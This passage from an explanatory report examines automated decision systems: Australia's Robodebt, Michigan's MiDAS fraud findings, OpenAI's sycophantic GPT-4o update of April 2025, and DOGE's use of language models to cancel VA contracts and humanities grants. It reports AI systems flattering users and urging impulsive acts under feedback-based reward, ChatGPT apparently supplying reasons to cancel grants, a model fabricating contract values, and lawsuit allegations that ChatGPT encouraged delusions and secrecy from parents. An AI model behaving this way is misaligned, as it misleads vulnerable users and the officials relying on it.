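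After the full release, evidence of errors came from outside the government. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister, saying that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Newspapers reported on people who had first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and on a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

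Instead, the department paused the online system in January 2017, improved it and restarted it. Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had begun an inquiry. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new internal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. It claimed that its earlier objection no longer applied because the scheme had since changed to let people correct the data, although the scheme had always let them do so. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited this for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

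Independent review by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which recipients could request, was the best regular check on the debts. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because income averaging alone could not prove that someone owed money. The department obtained other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could have appealed the decisions but did not. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that the same argument had already succeeded.

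In August 2018 outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The government changed course only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a court could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The minister announced on 19 November 2019 that the government would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

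The department knew how few people responded and how many debts depended on averaging, and it had received the tribunal's decisions. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commissioner found dishonesty and collusion to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. Better monitoring would have made little difference to officials who already had reason to doubt the scheme and continued it.

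### Refunds, compensation and accountability

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.751 billion of debts. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its recommendations included the publication of the rules behind automated decisions, a body to audit such systems, and the publication of important tribunal decisions on social security. Three government ministers, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, reported in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

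Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticisms of averaging had influenced one of the 2018 tribunal decisions, is less confident that this will prevent a repeat. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Robodebt's history supports his argument, since people already had a right to appeal and the government still issued hundreds of thousands of false or unproven debts.

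In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its finding that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the other department who were helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and it cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. The Greens, a political party, complained that those responsible had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

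The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The later inquiry attributed his failure to recognise the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argued that the findings supported his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. That is partly right, because officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings. Robodebt removed that check and applied the calculation automatically.

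In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further class action settlement of $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. An earlier settlement of $112 million did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The new payments are due before the end of 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt them from tax and income tests.

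Staff who report problems may still have reason to worry. In July 2026 a Services Australia employee alleged that the agency had mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar calculation but used it to issue fraud findings. An unemployed person can be overpaid by mistake, but fraud requires intentional misrepresentation, which wage records alone cannot show.

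The agency has not published exactly how MiDAS worked. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged people for possible fraud. It sent each of them a questionnaire, due in ten days, through a mailbox on the benefits website that people no longer claiming benefits had little reason to check. MiDAS then notified them by letter that they had been charged with fraud, and after a 30-day appeal period it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 had no human review.

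The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency had also spread people's pay evenly over a whole quarter to show that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. If someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed $300 a week for the other seven, averaging would assign them $600 of pay in every week. They would then appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

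All $2,100 of the benefit would then look fraudulent. A document in the files of the Maryland General Assembly puts Michigan's penalty at 400% of the alleged fraud, the highest in the United States. That penalty would add $8,400, so this person would owe $10,500 despite having done nothing wrong.

GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a major fault in importing records meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a government lawyer disclosed in court that the state had also used MiDAS to reassess claims going back six years before October 2013. As in Australia, people were asked about jobs they might barely remember.

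### Error rates with and without staff

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. After federal officials raised concerns, it began to re-examine its earlier findings. In 2016 it reviewed cases that MiDAS had decided alone, and in 2017 it moved on to those where staff had some involvement. The first column comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the second from the agency's announcement of May 2017, when it was about halfway through the review.

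| | MiDAS alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Fraud finding reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Fraud finding upheld | 1,462 | 7,582 |
| Reversal rate | 93.5% | 47.5% |

Dale (2023), then the agency's director, confirmed the first rate in a letter to the state's auditor, writing that the system "was found to have a 93% error rate" in making false fraud findings. The letter is not neutral, because Dale was blaming an earlier governor's technology for problems the auditor had criticised, but it agrees with the counts from 2016.

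The difference of 46 percentage points does not measure how much staff improved the decisions, because nobody had assigned cases to staff at random. Staff may have been more likely to handle cases in which the claimant had replied or an employer had sent more information, and those would have been easier to decide correctly with or without a person. The automatic group probably included more people who never saw the questionnaire. Fraud may also have been more common in one group.

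A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the reversals in the staff group, the original finding had relied on quarterly averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer provided weekly figures, and employers were often slow to cooperate. Some people who had worked while claiming benefits may therefore have had their fraud findings reversed for lack of proof.

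Staff could offer little protection. The same percentage amounts to about 4,950 reversed cases in which someone at the agency had been involved and the averaging still went through. Staff were following the agency's practice at the time, much as Australian officers did in the manual version of Robodebt. The other reversals number roughly 1,920, or 13% of the cases reviewed.

The final figures are less certain. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the finished review covered 62,784 cases and reversed 85% of them. The document in the Maryland General Assembly files applies the 85% only to the 40,195 cases the algorithm decided alone. The second version fits the halfway results better, because the first would require at least 58% of the cases with staff involvement to be wrong, even if every automatic finding had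 been reversed. The automatic error rate for the whole period was therefore probably nearer 85% than 93%, still far above the staff figure.

Michigan also reviewed cases that had not been appealed. That evidence was missing in the UnitedHealth case, where the reversal rate on appeal might have had little to do with the error rate among people who never appealed. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld. When the agency then checked thousands of cases, appealed or not, it upheld about 7% of the automated findings. The appeal results were an accurate warning, and the state could have acted on it before so many people lost wages and tax refunds.

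### The Michigan lawsuits

A group of residents and the Sugar Law Center, a legal organisation in Detroit, sued the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in federal court. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement that committed it to several changes, many of them already made. It would send fraud decisions by post as well as email, obtain wage records that let it assign pay to particular weeks, and wait for the result of an appeal before collecting money. Trained staff had been reviewing every possible fraud case since August 2015.

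The weekly wage records may be the most useful of these changes. Without them, a staff reviewer would have only the quarterly total that MiDAS used and might well make the same mistake.

The settlement did not compensate everyone who had lost money. The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in August 2017, but these did not make up for harms such as missed rent payments or bankruptcies. The lawyer Jennifer Lord had filed a separate class action in state court in 2015. In that case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed later that year to settle for $20 million.

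### Volume, cost and consistency

The agencies had practical reasons for automating. Australia had 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and officers handling 20,000 files a year would have needed about 43 years to get through them. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (August 2015) reported that state officials were still defending MiDAS, saying it was saving money, streamlining the process and rooting out fraud.

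The Australian figure overstates the value of the backlog. A mismatch was not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most promising 20,000 or so files from each of those years. The Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money. It is unknown how many of the remaining debts were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

Australia expected most of its savings to come from recovered overpayments, but the Royal Commission found that minimal staff involvement was critical to achieving them. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) likewise describes MiDAS as designed to save money partly by removing human review. An agency that counts only the salaries it no longer pays will overestimate its savings, because it leaves out work that has to be done later. Australia later hired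 temporary staff, and Michigan had to re-examine tens of thousands of cases.

Consistency is a better argument for automation. A program applies one rule to everyone, while two officers may treat the same file differently, as the Kentucky and Virginia judges did with similar defendants. But the rule has to distinguish the cases that the law distinguishes. In the Australian example, someone who earns $650 every fortnight has the same annual income as someone who earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year. Averaging over the year therefore treats them as identical, even though the law entitles them to different amounts of benefit.

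In the Senate committee text reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), witnesses critical of Robodebt accepted that data-matching, or comparing records, has a legitimate role. Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, argued in the same text that a mismatch should lead only to further investigation by an officer.

Software could do some of that investigation. If an employer's dates show that a person earned all their wages while not on benefit, software can close the case without involving anyone. A mistake would cost the government money it might have recovered. If the department sends a debt notice without a check, the recipient bears the cost of a mistake, and may have no payslips left and less money than the department to spend on disputing the debt.

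## A general-purpose chatbot used as a confidant

Robodebt and MiDAS were each built for one task, so anyone could compare the software's purpose with the agency's use of it. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is a general-purpose chatbot. People use it to fix spreadsheets, plan meals and write letters, and some also tell it about a failing marriage or thoughts of suicide. Whether these personal conversations count as off-label use depends on the purpose OpenAI intended for the product, and the company's account of that purpose changed during 2025.

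### What OpenAI meant ChatGPT for

Of the four parts of an intended use, OpenAI is most specific about the population. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that users must be at least 13 and that those under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission. The purpose is far broader. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a note from spring 2025, gives the goal as helping people to "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". That covers decisions as serious as leaving a husband and as minor as repainting a kitchen. The setting is wherever the user has a phone, and the user makes the decision.

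The user is therefore usually the only person who reviews the chatbot's answers. A radiologist can reject a model's output on a patient's behalf, but someone who asks ChatGPT whether the neighbours are spying on them has to judge the answer alone. They have the time and authority to reject it, but may lack the information to assess it or, during a mental illness, the ability to do so.

Acceptable-use policies offer little protection here, because a person looking for comfort is not usually trying to misuse anything.

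OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave whatever the topic, discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. When ChatGPT became much more sycophantic in April 2025, people who asked it for personal advice were still using it for its stated purpose, but the model's behaviour had departed from its design.

### How much of the use is personal

The best public measurement comes from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. They took a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no researcher had to read it. They checked the method by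 comparing the model's choices with human ones on a public set of chatbot conversations.

Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up about 77% of use. "Relationships and personal reflection" accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. These results contradict a *Harvard Business Review* article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote the paper, points out in his newsletter, forklightning, that the article drew on online forums such as Reddit and Quora. People who post about their chatbot are probably not typical users.

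Users on consumer plans sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be roughly 50 million a day.

The true share of personal advice may also be higher, because each message went into only one category. The classifier might label a question about how to tell a partner about a debt as how-to advice, and a request for a draft of that message as personal writing. Questions about health and self-care counted as practical guidance.

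Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations and messages from people who said they were under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of sharing their messages for training. They had privacy and practical reasons for this, but people may be especially likely to delete a conversation about an affair or a suicide attempt. The 1.9% is also a share of messages rather than users, so it could come from many users who each mention a quarrel once or from a few who talk to ChatGPT at length.

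In October 2026, after several states sued OpenAI, the company gave figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Levy reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Neither figure rules out heavy personal use. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also confide in it, and the average would still be under 15 minutes if 99 teenagers used it for ten minutes a day and one used it for eight hours.

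### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness before it began releasing another on 24 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

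The way OpenAI trains these updates is part of the explanation. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may reflect correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. The result depends on how much weight each signal has. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

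A simplified example with invented scores shows how this can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job in anger.

| | Main signal | User feedback | Total at 90/10 weighting | Total at 60/40 weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that raises doubts | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Answer that praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Given the same two answers, training favours the one that raises doubts at the first weighting and the one that offers praise at the second. At the second weighting, the main signal still scores the answer that raises doubts higher.

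In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the feedback buttons may not have been the only cause.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. The model generally did well on standard tests of ability and behaviour. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

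OpenAI released the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training reward. A model trained to get users' approval will tend to do well when a test measures that approval, just as nH Predict would look accurate if insurers stopped paying on the day it forecast.

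The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to what its testers noticed.

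### A known use that OpenAI did not measure

In the same account, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". OpenAI had seen less of this use a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

That defence is partly true. Daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025. If 1.9% were personal in both months, the number of personal messages would have grown from about 9 million a day to about 50 million without any change in what the average user did. A use that seemed marginal at 9 million messages a day could affect a great many people at 50 million.

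But OpenAI knew that people used its chatbot as a confidant. It already tested answers about suicide, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI said this research was not yet part of its process for approving releases. Chatterji and colleagues adapted a classifier that OpenAI's research teams used to sort requests, so the company could probably also have counted personal conversations.

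This differs from a use that nobody foresaw. Nurses at the University of Virginia's hospital used a deterioration score to divide patients among themselves, and the researchers learned of this only by asking. A developer can discover such uses by looking at what people do without deciding in advance what to look for. Once it knows about a use, it needs a test for the risk that use brings and someone with the authority to stop a release that fails. OpenAI had not foreseen how its training changes would combine, but it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and still had no test for it.

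### Estimates of users in distress

Six months after the rollback, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of weekly ChatGPT users. The table converts these shares to numbers of people, assuming 700 million weekly users, the July 2025 figure from Chatterji and colleagues.

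| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.03% |

The rows cannot be added up because one person may show more than one sign. In the middle row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

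OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the estimates a great deal. The same problem affects medical screening when a condition is rare. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users (0.15%) are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 1,350 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other users, it will flag about 11,300 people in all, which suggests a rate of 1.1%. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other users, it will flag about 2,350 people, which suggests a rate of 0.23%. OpenAI's post does not give its detector's error rates, so readers can't tell how far off the published figures might be.

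The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already ill. To distinguish harm from the chatbot from existing illness, researchers would need to know what users' mental health was like before they started using ChatGPT and what happened to them afterwards.

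Even so, the estimates were a real change. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. In the same post, it said ChatGPT could provide a "supportive space" for working through feelings and encourage people to contact friends, relatives or a professional. In May the company had said it had not focused on personal advice, but by October it was presenting emotional support as a legitimate use of the product.

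### Safeguards since 2025

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls that September and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch to another model is temporary and applies to single messages, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and expanded access to crisis helplines.

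OpenAI updated the default model itself on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI estimated that in actual use, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness and suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. It also tested the model on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

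| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Previous GPT-5: answers meeting the standard | Updated GPT-5: answers meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental illness | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The first column is the most independent evidence because clinicians judged those answers, while OpenAI's own software scored the other two columns. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so some of the answers were hard to classify. All the figures describe ChatGPT's answers and don't measure what users did next.

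The 27% figure also shows how important it is to have the right test. When OpenAI released that version of GPT-5 on 15 August 2025, its standard safety tests did not yet include mental health emergencies other than suicide. The company had promised more than three months earlier to take model behaviour more seriously.

Another weakness is that a request can look harmless on its own. A question about the dose of a common medicine is more worrying if the user described a suicide plan the night before. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in May 2026 to deal with this (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A separate model writes a short factual note when a conversation suggests a serious risk, and ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations for a limited time.

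In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could omit an important detail or make ChatGPT treat a safe user as dangerous. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the extra caution did not seem to make ChatGPT much worse for ordinary users.

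OpenAI planned software to estimate whether a user is under 18. By June 2026 it was giving a more protective version of ChatGPT to anyone whose age it was unsure of, according to its statement in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards and parental controls, followed in August, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

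### Evidence of benefit

People find ChatGPT's advice useful. Chatterji and colleagues found that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, and that users and an automated classifier both rated these higher for quality than requests to carry out a task. People who signed up early also used ChatGPT more over time. The paper cites an estimate that generative AI as a whole was worth at least $97 billion more to American consumers in 2024 than they paid for it.

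Growing use is weaker evidence of benefit for a confidant than for a cookery assistant. A cook finds out within an hour whether a recipe worked, but a person whose suspicions ChatGPT has confirmed may be pleased with the answer for months. Users in the trial of the April update also liked that model. Growing use could mean that people benefit, have become dependent, or both.

Judging by OpenAI's usage figures, most personal conversations are probably not a sign of dependence. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment in 0.03% of messages, while 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Even if every message in the first group also belonged to the second, that would be about one in 63. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different methods. The remaining messages might come from someone rehearsing an apology to a sister, or someone awake at night with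 nobody else to talk to, and a ban on personal advice would also stop them from using ChatGPT this way.

OpenAI could measure the benefit more directly. It already gives different versions of its models to different groups of users at random. A month later, it could ask volunteers from each group how they were sleeping, whether they had seen friends and whether they had regretted taking the advice. Their answers could show which version left people better off, unlike a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation.

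### The lawsuits

Private plaintiffs sued first. Adam Raine, an American teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after allegedly discussing his plan at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and wrongful death, as Asianet Newsable reported. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four complaints in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones in California. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Courts have combined many of the Californian cases into a single proceeding. The allegations in these suits are not established facts.

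In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits.

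According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. Levy reports that Arizona also says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

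Texas followed on 23 October with a suit alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that the attorney general was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. This is a reason to read the state's press statements with care, but it has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

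OpenAI replied to the eight states by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. It wants states to make rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

OpenAI's account of April 2025 could support either side. It shows that the company released a model without testing for a risk it had already discussed, and that it noticed the problem and began to withdraw the model within four days. Both sides would probably agree that users rewarded agreeable answers and that training then produced more of them, but they disagree about whether OpenAI wanted that result. The Decoder describes the October 2025 safeguards as a shift away from an earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. That push fits the states' account, but a company might also want a warmer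 chatbot simply because people prefer one.

OpenAI has used a different defence in a case about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This may be a good defence in a case about one user, but it is less useful against a claim that the company misled the public about risks to users in general, because OpenAI can estimate those risks without predicting what any one person will do.

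Such estimates can also be used against the company that publishes them. A plaintiff can quote the 0.15% figure in court, but has no such figure to quote against a competitor that never made an estimate. Unless courts and regulators treat a failure to measure a known risk as a fault in itself, a company's lawyers will have a reason to advise against measuring it.

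## Language models used by US agencies to sort contracts, grants and recruits

In spring 2025 a US official used ChatGPT to help decide which scholars would lose their government grants. A person who asks ChatGPT for advice can ignore the answer, but these scholars did not know it was being used. The system needed a spreadsheet and a 25-word instruction, whereas Robodebt had needed two departments, a Cabinet committee and a year of pilots.

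The official worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending. Another DOGE employee used a language model to sort contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote the VA script. He used it to give a language model information about each contract and ask whether the contract was "munchable", his word for one the VA could cancel. According to the news organisation ProPublica, he told the model to label anything not "directly supporting patient care" as munchable.

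Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's work, includes part of the prompt. The model had to describe who the contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. It also had to spare medical records systems and health care IT that directly supported patient care. These instructions don't make clear whether to keep a contract for internet service, which a hospital needs but which doesn't itself treat patients. The model marked one such contract as cancellable. Brandon Roberts, a ProPublica journalist who examined the script and its results, told GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, that the prompt was long, confusing and full of ambiguities.

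The model also fabricated contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica's report as republished by Truthout. A thousand contracts at that value would total $34 billion, so anyone who added up the values would have had reason to doubt them. The script used outdated, inexpensive models. A better model might have got the values right, but it could not have determined from a contract whether a hospital could manage without the service. The code also suggested that the VA planned to bring services in-house, but Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts* notes that the VA had not explained how it would do so while cutting staff.

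Lavingia accepted that there had been mistakes, but said the script only produced a list, with the "munchable" contracts at the top, which he gave to VA employees. He told ProPublica that other people decided what to cancel and that no contract ended "without human review". If so, the script was closer to the way Australian officers chose files before Robodebt than to Robodebt itself.

It is much less clear whether the review was adequate. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's stonewalling left him with no confidence that anyone had checked whether the cancelled contracts were wasteful or duplicates. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellation of hundreds of contracts, ProPublica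 reported. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know how many munchable labels the reviewers rejected. A reviewer in a hurry may accept the label and never reach a wasteful contract at the bottom of the list.

### The humanities grants

The evidence about the grants is much better, because their recipients sued and obtained the spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony of the people involved. The federal judge's ruling of 7 May, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes the process in detail.

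The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for work such as books, archives and museum programmes. Outside experts and staff assess each application, then a council that includes 26 private citizens makes a recommendation to the chair, who decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only "a couple" of grants being terminated in about two decades, all because the recipient had broken the terms.

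In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated their connection to DEI and similar subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable.

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. McMahon's ruling includes these answers:

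| Grant | Related to DEI? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | Recognises their contributions |
| War literature for veterans and a West Texas community | No | Focuses on veterans |
| An edition of surviving Roman laws | Yes | Adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts | Yes | Shares cultural heritage |
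| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | Celebrates the period's architecture and culture |

ChatGPT also flagged a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system, and DOGE cancelled the grant (Rogelberg, 2026).

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That would be a form of sycophancy, but the wording of the question alone may explain many of the answers. Almost any history project relates to culture or heritage in some way, and the words "at all" in the question mean that even a slight connection counts as a yes.

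### From a label to a cancelled grant

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so the label decided the outcome. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

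Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, was the obvious person to catch the mistakes, but nobody had told him that a chatbot had written the reasons. On 1 April 2025 he asked Fox to spare grants where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the reasons, he said that several did not identify anything related to DEI.

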